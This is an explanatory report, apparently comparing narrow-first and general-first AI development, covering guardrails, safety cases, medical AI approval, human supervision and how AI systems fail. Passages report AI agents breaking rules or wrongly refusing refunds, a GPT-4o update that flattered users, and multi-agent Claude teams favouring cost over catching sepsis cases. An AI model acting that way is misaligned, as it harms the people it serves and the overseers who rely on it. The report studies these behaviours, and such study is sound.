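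METR does not publish a 99% horizon, partly because a few faulty tasks could ruin the estimate. If design mistakes made 1% of the tasks impossible, a perfect agent would appear only 99% reliable.

METR's tasks are also mostly self-contained problems that a program can mark. Agents do substantially worse when METR judges their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. Newsroom America reports that, in the November update, models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning probably explains part of this gap, since developers can use it most easily where a program can check the answer.

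### Retries and tests

Developers can also make a general system more reliable without changing the model, by adding other software around it. The simplest method is to have the system attempt each task several times. Agent B's pass@5 of 99% means that at least one of five attempts is almost always correct, but a company benefits only if it can tell which one. In programming, it can run automatic tests and keep the first attempt that passes.

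The quality of the tests then limits the reliability of the system. Suppose the tests accept every correct program and also accept a share f of the wrong ones. If the agent keeps trying until something passes, the accepted program is correct with probability:

p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

With p = 0.6, Agent B is 94% reliable when the tests accept 10% of bad programs and 99.3% reliable when they accept 1%. Further attempts do not raise either figure.

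Retries can do harm when the agent can't do the task. If it makes 20 wrong attempts and the tests accept 10% of wrong answers, there is an 88% chance that at least one passes. The company then probably has a faulty program that it believes is sound, whereas after a single attempt it would probably have learned that the agent had failed.

Voting needs no tests because the system picks the most common answer. Meyerson and colleagues used it to solve a million-step puzzle without errors, but it would not help with the 40 tasks that Agent A always fails. Both methods are safest when the attempts have no outside effects. A developer can let an agent write a program five times in a sealed copy of the company's systems, but should not let it issue a refund five times to see which attempt was right.

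### Rules that code can enforce

An action with outside effects needs a check before it happens. In Waymo's cars, a validation layer checks each proposed path. For AI agents, Hong and colleagues recommend symbolic guardrails, which are ordinary code that blocks any action that breaks a fixed rule. For example, before an airline's agent cancels a ticket, the code can confirm that the ticket belongs to the customer in the conversation. The model cannot override the check, because the check does not depend on the model's judgment.

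A guardrail can only enforce rules that someone has written down, and it is hard to list in advance everything a general assistant must not do. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of agents and found that 61% gave the agent no rules and another 24% gave only vague goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". Only seven had rules precise enough to verify. Five of these applied their rules across all of an agent's tasks, and all five were for agents with a limited job.

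The researchers then took three limited jobs and examined each rule to see whether code could enforce it.

| Agent's job | Rules | Rules that code can enforce | Share of those that need only a check on the tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service (τ²-Bench) | 51 | 42 (82%) | 81% |
| Voice assistant in a car (CAR-bench) | 18 | 17 (94%) | 65% |
| Medical records (MedAgentBench) | 57 | 34 (60%) | 47% |

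Overall, code could enforce 74% of the rules, and 95% of those needed only simple methods. These included checking tool calls, requiring the customer to confirm an action, and replacing the model's message with a fixed one. The medical figures are the least certain, because that benchmark had no safety rules of its own and the researchers had language models write plausible ones.

Most of the remaining rules concerned tone, invented facts, the order of a conversation, or common sense. One rule forbids the airline's agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and code cannot reliably decide what counts as asking. The airline could block the payment until the customer types the exact word "compensation", which would be easy to enforce but would turn away customers who worded a valid claim differently.

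Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5, a better model, also reduced the share of τ²-Bench runs that broke a rule from 52% to 20%, but few airlines would accept an agent that breaks rules that often. When the rules appeared only in the agents' instructions, agents broke enforceable ones in 20% to 78% of tasks, depending on the test, and adding guardrails eliminated these violations.

In these tests, the agents completed as many tasks with such blocks as without them, or more, although people often worry that blocks make agents less useful. This may be because the agents could learn from a blocked action what was wrong and try something else. But a guardrail doesn't ensure that the agent will choose the best of the permitted actions. An agent that is blocked from refunding the wrong person may still refuse a refund that a customer is owed.

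### Giving a general model fewer tools

Guardrails work best when the agent has few tools, and removing tools is also the easiest way to make a general model narrower. An airline's agent that can only look up, change and cancel bookings cannot delete the company's files, however capable the model is with computers.

Fewer tools can also make an agent less sensitive to how people phrase a request. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is why rewording did less damage on τ-bench than on GAIA. An agent that slightly misreads "end my plan" still has only a few valid actions. On the open web, the same misreading can lead it into a completely different search, and later steps build on the mistake.

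Removing a model's tools leaves its knowledge intact, so anyone who obtains the model can connect new tools. Developers who want a lasting limit have to change the model itself.

### Distillation and filtered training data

One way to do this is distillation, which Waymo uses to fit its large models into cars. If the large model teaches a smaller one only one job, the smaller model can run fast with little compute and may never learn much else. It also copies the large model's mistakes and has less general knowledge for handling unusual cases.

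Another method is to leave a subject out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried to build language models without knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. They used a list of suspicious terms and a trained classifier to filter out documents on the subject, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) from scratch on what was left. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation required.

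The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tests. To simulate an attack, the researchers then trained the models on 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models that developers had made safe after training. This resistance matters most for models that anyone can download and modify.

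But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt. A model that never learned a subject might look it up if it had a web browser, so filtering works better when the model's tools are also restricted. Filtering also works well for facts, which appear in documents that a classifier can find. Nobody could filter out skills like persuasion or planning as cleanly, because they appear in writing about almost everything.

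Filtering the training data leaves a model general except in the area filtered out. To narrow a model to a single job this way, a developer would have to remove nearly all the data, which may damage the skill the developer wants to keep.

### Why some narrow skills may need broad training

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark investigate this problem in *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025). They trained small networks on artificial puzzles using strings of ones and zeros. In each puzzle, the network had to learn to tell whether certain positions in the string contained an odd or even number of ones, without being told which positions mattered. Some puzzles were simple, and others combined the positions from several simple puzzles.

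Networks trained on both the simple puzzles and a combined puzzle learned the combined one much faster than networks trained on it alone. In some cases, networks could learn it only if they also trained on the simple puzzles.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose solving a puzzle means finding the right three positions out of 30, which can be chosen in 4,060 ways. A network that learns four such puzzles separately can do four manageable searches and then combine the results. A network trained only on the combined puzzle has to find all 12 positions at once, out of about 86 million possible choices. A nearly correct choice gives no better answers than a random one, so the network gets no sign that it is getting closer.

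If real skills build on one another in this way, even developers who want a narrow product may need broad training. A company building a medical model, for example, might first have to teach it language, arithmetic and some everyday knowledge. However, the puzzles are deliberately extreme. Real tasks usually reward partial progress, and AlphaGo and AlphaFold became excellent without learning about the rest of the world. The effect probably matters more for jobs that involve language and people than for games or proteins.

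### Why skills are hard to cut out

A developer could instead train a general model and then remove everything except the skill they want. One method is pruning, which deletes parts of a network, such as individual neurons, that the skill doesn't seem to need. Pruning would work perfectly if each skill had its own neurons.

Michaud and colleagues found that a model's skills often share neurons. Removing the unwanted skills therefore also damages the wanted one, and keeping everything the wanted skill uses leaves parts of the others in place. Even so, pruning a large model and then retraining it could produce a better narrow model than distillation did.

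They also tried to separate the skills before cutting. They continued to train the model on the wanted task while adding a penalty for every group of weights, such as all the weights of one neuron, that stayed in use:

total loss = error on the wanted task + λ × (sum of the sizes of all the groups)

The number λ sets how strong the penalty is. If a neuron barely helps with the task, the penalty on it outweighs its contribution, so training shrinks it towards zero and the developer can delete it. The wanted skill gradually moves into fewer neurons. If λ is too high, training weakens that skill too.

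Another approach is unlearning, which trains a model to stop showing a skill. The skill often remains in the model, and a little more training brings it back. Lee, Foote and colleagues, in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), found that this can be partly fixed by training a new or partly scrambled model on the outputs of the model after unlearning. The second model learns to copy the first one's behavior without inheriting the hidden skill. In small experiments with language and arithmetic, this made the removal about as lasting as training from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% as much computing. Nobody has shown that it works as well on the largest models.

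### What improved with scale and what needed a smaller scope

More capable models have become more reliable at completing long tasks with checkable answers, following rules, coping with broken tools and estimating their average success rate. These gains all support the case for the general-first path, but none has yet reached the level that unsupervised work with serious consequences would require.

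Scale has done much less to help agents get the same result every time or recognise which tasks they will get wrong. Agents do both better in the airline simulation than on the open web, which suggests that a smaller scope helps, although the difference in difficulty may explain part of the gap. The evidence that a smaller scope helps is clearer for forbidden actions. Larger models took these actions less often, but only fixed rules eliminated any of them, and people could write those rules because the agent's job was limited.

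Both approaches have helped least with work that depends on judgment. Narrowing an agent's scope makes it easier to block an outrageous compensation decision, but the agent still has to work out what a fair one would be.

A developer who starts with a general system and needs very few failures will therefore probably limit the product, as Tesla did with its taxis. The developer can restrict the system's tools and permissions without narrowing its training, and the experiments on narrow skills suggest that broad training is often worth keeping.

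## Human supervision and safety certification

Limiting a product's tools and permissions also makes it easier for others to oversee. Oversight includes approval, in which a regulator or customer decides before use whether a system is safe enough, and supervision, in which a person watches it work and steps in when it goes wrong. A driverless Waymo car relies mainly on approval, while a Tesla on FSD (Supervised) relies mainly on its owner's supervision. Approval is much easier for a narrow system, but supervision tends to get harder as a system improves, whether it is narrow or general.

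### From a stated purpose to a safety case

Engineers often justify approval with a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. Britain has required offshore oil operators to write safety cases since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

The American authorisation of IDx-DR follows much the same logic. IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to blood vessels that can cause blindness. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed it to give a result without a doctor looking at the images. No AI system in any field of medicine had received that permission from the FDA before. The approval can be broken into five steps:

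1. State the purpose. IDx-DR detects "more than mild" retinopathy in adults who have diabetes but no diagnosis of retinopathy, using one model of camera.
2. List the hazards. The system can only report disease, report no disease or reject the photographs, so there are few ways for it to cause harm.
3. Build a test set. The purpose determines which patients to test, who should photograph them and what counts as a right answer.
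4. Set the pass mark before the trial.
5. Argue from the results, and from the safeguards around the system, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

The FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics reproduces, pairs each hazard with safeguards:

| Hazard | Likely harm | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Missed disease | Late treatment | Clinical trial, software checks, a protocol for later changes, warnings on the label |
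| False alarm | An unnecessary eye examination | Clinical trial, software checks, a protocol for later changes |
| Poor photographs | No usable result | Staff training, tests with novice operators, instructions on the label |

The hazard list can be this short only because IDx-DR's purpose is so limited. For example, the label includes a warning that the system doesn't screen for glaucoma, so the trial did not have to measure how well it detects glaucoma.

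### The IDx-DR trial in numbers

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial, which the manufacturer funded. It enrolled 900 people at ten primary care clinics, and the researchers could analyse 819 of them. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. Professional photographers then took more detailed images, which three expert readers used to decide who had the disease.

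| | Readers found disease | Readers found no disease |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR reported disease | 173 | 65 |
| IDx-DR reported no disease | 25 | 556 |
| Total | 198 | 621 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease that a test catches, here 173 of 198, or 87.4%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients that it clears, here 556 of 621, or 89.5%. The published figures are 87.2% and 90.7% because the researchers used a statistical model and corrected the specificity to account for the extra high-risk patients they had recruited.

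IDx-DR met its targets of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. But the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be below 85%. The formal statistical test used lower thresholds of 75% for sensitivity and 77.5% for specificity, which the system clearly beat.

The FDA accepted a system that works without a doctor and misses one case in eight because retinopathy progresses slowly and repeat tests give more chances to find it. The same miss rate would be unacceptable for a disease that kills within days. The safety case therefore depends on how patients use the test as well as on its accuracy. IDx-DR also caught 37 of the 38 cases that threatened the patient's sight. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly had found between 33% and 73% of cases.

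The trial also showed why a test set has to match the setting where the software will be used. An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity in a laboratory. Abràmoff and colleagues attributed the drop partly to the novice photographers and partly to the stricter comparison, since the experts' images covered more than twice as much of the retina.

A smaller study tested consistency by having three operators photograph 24 people ten times each on two cameras. IDx-DR gave 23 of them the same result every time and gave the other person the same result nine times out of ten. General agents are much less consistent on open-ended work.

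The approval covers a particular version of the software, so the manufacturer must return to the FDA before releasing a change that could significantly affect safety. Current US regulations, in eCFR's *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices*, require a protocol for such changes for every device of this type, along with hazard analysis, clinical testing and operator training.

### The same software outside its approved conditions

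*Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) found that the system gave a result for only 555 of 875 patients (63.4%) at a German diabetes hospital, compared with 96% in the American trial. Staff could not get any image for 92 patients, and the software judged the images of another 228 unusable.

The hospital used the system differently. Staff did not give patients drops to widen their pupils, although 23.6% of the American participants had needed them to get a result. They could not retake photographs that the software rejected, and they sometimes used a second model of camera. Practice also made a difference, as nearly half of one medical student's cases were unusable on the first day but none were by the fourth.

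Most of these failures were safe because the software gave no result instead of an unreliable one. When it did give a result, it overstated the severity of the disease in 41% of patients and understated it in 4.8%. Too many false alarms can overwhelm eye clinics, but they are less dangerous than missed disease. The results show that an approval can become much weaker evidence that the software works well when the camera or routine changes, even if the software and the disease stay the same.

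### Autonomous medical AI since 2018

Autonomous diagnosis has spread slowly. The FDA cleared two more systems for diabetic retinopathy, EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022. It has authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, according to MedTech Dive, but nearly all help a clinician rather than replace one.

European regulators have gone further in radiology. In September 2026 the German company Vara received certification for software that reports normal breast scans without a radiologist's review (Blake, 2026, *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*). Radiologists had already used Vara's software as an assistant. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied 463,094 women in Germany's screening programme and found that radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it. The radiologists chose when to use it, so the groups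 may have differed in other ways. Vara follows the narrow-first path by letting the software work alone on scans it classifies as clearly normal while people still read the rest.

Generative AI, which writes free text, is harder to approve. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market used it in a regulated way. The FDA had asked for public advice that August in a paper it called a basis for discussion (FDA, 2026). According to RAPS, one risk the FDA named was uncertainty about the limits of a device's intended use. AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices* reported that the agency suggested testing a device's competence on benchmarks and then confirming the results with patients. This is closer to how medical schools examine doctors, who also face cases nobody can list in advance.

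The agency would still tie approval to a particular use. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), a company could submit a file on its general model, but this would not authorise the model for any medical purpose. Each device maker would have to show that its own product was safe.

A pilot programme lets four companies offer digital health products without the usual authorisation if they report how the products perform. Critics complain that the companies largely set their own safety limits, according to Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026). The programme resembles iterative deployment, and it exposes patients to faults that a trial might have found.

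### When nobody can list the uses

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that the usual approval procedure does not work for general-purpose AI. Their July 2026 paper is about policing. A police force can ask one language model to draft an email, summarise a witness statement and decide which child-protection referrals are urgent. Each new use requires only a new prompt, so the list of purposes is never complete.

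If a system has no fixed purpose, the force can't write a complete hazard list or choose a representative test set. Setting a pass mark is also difficult because there is no single right way to summarise a case. A summary can mislead even when every sentence in it is true, for instance by leaving out an earlier threat. Evidence is also harder to reuse. A trial of face matching in one city is useful for judging face matching elsewhere, but a trial of burglary summaries may be little help in judging summaries of domestic abuse.

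Many policies reserve close scrutiny for high-stakes uses. Relins and Birks object that the stakes depend on what people later do with the output. For example, summarising an incident looks like routine office work, but a supervisor may later rely on the summary to decide whether a child is in danger.

They recommend a narrow tool wherever one is viable, but concede that often none will be, because the data do not exist, the task is too new or development costs too much. In those cases they want the police force to record why it needs a general model. They also want forces to stop using general models operationally until researchers have evidence on each task, and an independent regulator to decide when that evidence is good enough. They say less about the drawback of such a pause, which is that officers would keep doing the paperwork by hand and making their own errors.

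Relins and Birks count any product built on a general model as general, however limited its job. That seems too strict. If a force uses a language model only to sort reports into five categories, it can test the model on reports that experts have already sorted, much as the FDA tested IDx-DR. This procedure fails when the job is open-ended. Even for a narrow job, the force would have to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model, and a narrow interface would not remove biases the model learned in training.

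Another option is to build a safety case around a few disasters instead of every use, since the list of disasters can be short even if the uses are endless. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes three arguments a developer could make about a powerful general model. The developer could argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, or that it is trustworthy enough not to try. However, the argument from inability stops holding as models become more capable, and a police force could not use any of these arguments to judge whether a summary is fair.

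### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act combines both approaches. Most of its requirements depend on a system's intended purpose, meaning the use its provider describes in instructions, sales material and technical documents. If the purpose is high-risk, such as choosing job applicants or judging the reliability of evidence in a criminal case, the provider must identify foreseeable risks, test the system and make human oversight possible. The provider must also consider foreseeable misuse, so it cannot avoid responsibility just by describing the purpose very narrowly.

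Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, whatever their use. Providers must document each model and give information to companies that build on it. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, delayed the high-risk rules, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The main dates are now:

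| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission's powers to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk purposes that the Act lists, including some in policing and hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules |

The EU's AI Act already regulates general models, but its rules for high-risk uses do not apply yet. Once they do, an organisation that uses a general system for a high-risk purpose its provider did not intend will take on the provider's duties. A police force could then have to justify the safety of a model it cannot inspect. The Act can also exempt systems that only prepare material for a human's assessment, which may include some that produce the kind of summaries that worry Relins and Birks.

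### Why a system that is usually right is hard to watch

The Act calls for human overseers of high-risk systems to remain aware that they may rely too much on the output. Experiments on attention suggest that this awareness will not be enough.

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. The tools were no harder to see when they were rare, but the volunteers had become used to answering "no".

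Supervisors can also lose track of what is happening, as in Google's employee trial, and expertise doesn't always prevent this. *The Handoff Problem (Updated)* recounts how Raffi Krikorian, who once ran Uber's self-driving division, was in his Tesla when it hit a wall, after three years of using Full Self-Driving. He felt the car behave oddly during a turn and took the wheel, but too late to avoid the crash.

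### Studies of drivers

Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021), from IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, lent cars to 20 volunteers for a month and filmed them. Ten drove a Volvo whose Level 2 system controlled both steering and speed. At first, the system made little difference to their attention. By the end of the month, they were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually. The group was small, but the study compared the same people over time as they got used to the system.

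Reminders to pay attention are only partly effective. Mueller and colleagues at IIHS (2024) followed 14 people who used Tesla's Autopilot, an earlier driver-assistance system, for just over 12,000 miles. The drivers triggered 3,858 attention warnings, roughly one every three miles. Most responded quickly, so the warnings rarely escalated. But with experience, drivers learned how to satisfy the system, not necessarily how to supervise it, and they took their hands off the wheel again sooner after each warning stopped.

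Watching the road may not be enough to supervise an automated car safely. In a controlled experiment reported in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), 76 people supervised a very reliable car on a test track for about half an hour. The researchers told them about the system's limits, and reminders kept their eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. The car then failed to avoid an object in its path, either a garbage bag or a stationary vehicle. Twenty-one people (28%) hit the object while looking straight at it. Many seem to have expected the car to react, which a camera that checks where drivers are looking would not have detected.

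None of these studies measured how often supervised cars crash on public roads, so driver assistance could still prevent more crashes than inattention causes. But the studies are evidence against treating a human driver as a dependable backup.

### Studies of people checking AI output

Someone who reviews a document usually has more time than a driver. Even so, an AI's suggestion can pull experts towards a wrong answer. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists 50 breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The share of scans that the radiologists rated correctly fell sharply when the suggestion was wrong:

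| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| High | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Real screening involves far fewer wrong suggestions and far fewer cancers, so these percentages do not apply directly to clinics.

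General models have a similar effect. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had been trained in using AI. Each doctor worked through six cases with advice from a language model. One group received only correct advice, while the other received advice with planted errors in three of the cases. The first group scored about 85% on diagnostic reasoning and the second about 73%, although the doctors were free to ignore the advice.

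Regular help from AI may also weaken the skills people need to check its work. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot polyps. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

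Relins and Birks make a more basic objection to human review of general models. A doctor can compare a risk score with what else they know about the patient. But to find out what a model left out of a 60-page case file, an officer may have to read all 60 pages, which is the work the model was supposed to save. Their objection applies to omissions, but other errors are much easier to check. If the summary gives a page number for each claim, the officer can check the important claims against the file, and a programmer can test code without rewriting it. Human review therefore works best when checking an answer takes much less effort than producing it.

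### The supervision paradox

As a system becomes more reliable, people supervise it less well, and this can happen long before the system is safe to leave alone. The volunteers who searched for tools provide a way to estimate the effect, if each tool stands for an AI error that a supervisor should catch:

| Errors per 1,000 outputs | Share the supervisor misses | Errors missed per 1,000 outputs |
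|---|---|---|
| 500 | 7% | 35 |
| 100 | 16% | 16 |
| 10 | 30% | 3 |

More reliable systems are still safer overall in this example, but uncaught errors fall only about 12-fold while total errors fall 50-fold. A company that expected supervisors to keep catching 93% of errors would predict 0.7 uncaught errors in the last row instead of 3.

Improving a system can also make the overall result worse, as in the earlier example of a tool whose users relaxed after it improved. The improvement needed to rule this out depends on the share m of errors that the supervisor misses at first. If the system becomes more than 1/m times as reliable, fewer errors will get through even if the supervisor stops looking altogether. For a supervisor who misses 10% of errors, that means more than a tenfold improvement. A very attentive driver who misses only 1% of a car's dangerous mistakes could become less safe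 if the driver relaxes enough after any improvement smaller than a hundredfold.

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) found a loss of this kind in an experiment where 181 professional recruiters assessed job applications with AI help. Recruiters with a better AI put in less effort and assessed the applications less accurately than those with a weaker one. They would probably have done better if they had thought their AI was mediocre.

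Companies can slow this decline in vigilance, which affects people but not the guardrails used on agents. Airport scanners insert images of fake weapons into real baggage X-rays so that screeners find something often enough to stay alert. Vara's software can let a radiologist judge a scan first and raise an alert only if it disagrees. Sending people only the doubtful answers would also help if general agents were better at identifying them.

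The paradox affects both paths, but general-first developers usually depend on supervision for longer because their products reach the public before they are reliable. Narrow-first developers can use trained staff for more of the supervision, then remove the supervisor in one small area.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a form of approval that would not depend on narrowness or on constant human attention. It has three parts:

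- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world.
- A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that other people can check.

For example, a general AI could propose settings for an electricity grid. The world model would describe the power lines and the demand, and the specification would forbid overloads. The verifier would accept settings only if it could prove that they kept the risk of an overload below a stated limit, so nobody would need to understand or trust the AI that proposed them.

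Mathematics already works somewhat like this. A proof checker can verify a proof by any AI, however unreliable, because a proof's validity depends only on the rules of logic. Mathematicians still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant.

The physical world is much harder to describe. Like Scientist AI's risk estimates, a guarantee covers only what is in the model, and the missing parts can dominate the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a verifier proves the chance of serious harm is below one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the world model leaves out something important. If nothing limits the harm in that case, the overall bound is:

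0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 1%

That is about 10,000 times the proved figure. Waymo's temporary flood rules had this kind of gap for burst water mains. Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that nobody has models of people, bodies or societies detailed enough to support strong guarantees, and that nobody could measure the starting conditions those models would need.

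Supporters can reply that a world model can allow for a range of possibilities instead of being exact, and the verifier can require an action to be safe under all of them. This makes the guarantee more trustworthy but rules out a larger number of useful actions. AI may also make the models and proofs much easier to write. But if an AI writes the world model too, people have to find out what it omitted, which is as hard as finding what a summary left out.

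The best early uses are probably in systems that engineers already understand well. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple designed, and looked for applications in areas such as energy and transport. The AI that proposes a plan could be completely general, but someone would still have to write a specification and a trustworthy world model for each area before using it there.

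## How narrow and general systems fail

The short hazard list behind IDx-DR's approval covers one patient at a time, with staff using the software for its stated purpose. Serious harm can also begin when many copies of a system fail together, when several systems interact badly, or when a user wants to hurt someone. Five kinds of failure help to compare the two paths:

- An edge error happens when a system meets a situation just outside the range it handles well.
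- A fleet-wide error happens when every copy of a system makes the same mistake at about the same time.
- A group failure happens when several systems each do their own job acceptably but the combined result is bad.
- Misuse happens when a system does what its user wants, and the user wants to cause harm.
- Spreading misbehaviour happens when training on one task changes how a system behaves on unrelated tasks.

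They differ in which path makes them likelier, how much harm they can do and how soon anyone notices.

### Errors at the edge of the domain

A narrow system will meet unfamiliar situations more often, because more of the world lies outside its domain, unless its operator can keep it away from them. But its makers know roughly where the domain ends and can design the system to stop there, as IDx-DR does when it rejects a poor photograph. For this to work, the system has to recognise the situation and stop in response. The Waymo car that prompted the flood recall detected the water but kept going and ended up in a creek, according to Auto Connected Car News' *When a Waymos Dives into a Creek All Robotaxis Get Recalled*.

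A general model can draw on more knowledge in an unfamiliar situation, but nobody has specified where its competence ends. It may answer an obscure tax question as fluently as a common one and get it wrong. When Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on open-ended tasks, the agents' stated confidence did not help identify the tasks they had failed.

Suppose (with invented numbers) that ten jobs in every 1,000 are unusual. A narrow system recognises nine of them and passes those to a person, but gets the tenth wrong without flagging it. A general system attempts all ten and gets two wrong, also without flagging them. The general system does more of the work but makes twice as many unflagged errors. If it could flag half of its errors, both systems would make the same number of unflagged errors.

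Edge errors usually harm one or a few people at a time. Bystanders notice them quickly on a road, but a wrong clause in a contract may go unnoticed for years. The harm is much greater when many copies of a system reach the same edge at once.

### The same error across a fleet

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Tech Newsday's *Waymo suspends San Francisco robotaxi service after power outage*. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) described Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with hazard lights flashing. Waymo paused its service that evening and resumed it the next afternoon.

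Waymo's cars treated a junction with a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes also asked a remote worker to confirm that this was the safest choice. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars got past more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut, but sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up. Waymo had introduced these checks early on as a precaution, and they had worked in smaller outages. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, and the cars need a connection to reach their remote workers.

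A cautious rule can stop much of a fleet. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company has 500 cars and 50 remote workers, and each request takes a worker one minute. On a normal day each car asks for help about once every 100 minutes, so the workers receive about five requests a minute and could answer 50. In a power cut, each car asks after every five minutes of driving. The workers can still answer only 50 requests a minute, so each car gets an answer once every ten minutes. It drives for five of those minutes and waits for the other five, so half the fleet is standing still at any moment. With 1,000 cars and the same staff, three-quarters would be standing still.

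Stanford CIS, Stanford University's centre for internet law, noted that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. That is difficult if remote workers handle each car separately.

An average failure rate doesn't reveal this danger. If 1,000 cars each stall on one day in 1,000, an average of one car stalls per day. If the stalls are independent, the chance that ten or more cars stall on the same day is about one in nine million. But a shared fault could produce the same average by causing no stalls for nearly three years and then stalling all 1,000 cars at once.

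A narrow scope does little to prevent errors across a fleet of self-driving cars, because every car runs the same software. Concentrating the fleet in a few cities can make these errors worse, since one power cut then affects a larger share of the cars. General models can fail on a larger scale, because banks, schools and hospitals may all use the same one. An OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, for example, affected people who had little else in common.

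People notice a stalled fleet at once, and a central operator can often fix it quickly. After the power cut, Waymo began sending all its cars an update that gives them information about regional outages. But a central update can also introduce a fault in every car, as the one behind the school-bus recall did. An earthquake or a fire would be a harder test, because stalled cars would block roads that emergency crews needed. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), the computer engineer Philip Koopman argued that if the cars mishandle a blackout, regulators should require proof that they could cope with an earthquake.

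### Groups of sound parts

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 is an example of narrow programs doing damage together while each followed its own rule. American share prices plunged within minutes, then recovered most of the loss in about half an hour. According to the joint report of the two federal market regulators, an automated program was selling a very large number of stock-index futures. It was set to supply 9% of recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster. An automatic five-second pause in futures trading helped to end the fall. Researchers still disagree about how much other causes contributed, including deceptive orders from a trader in London.

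Teams of AI agents can also fail because none of the agents acts. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single Claude agent with a team of nine agents running on the same model, in which a manager divided up the work among eight programmers. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions stated that a missed case was fatal, and that the program should catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

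Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between saving money and saving patients, and most teams put more weight on saving money than a single agent did.

The gap between teams and single agents was largest for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models. Its teams' programs caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than when it worked alone. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for the two weakest models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at about 3 points. A company therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent or of the same team on a different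 task.

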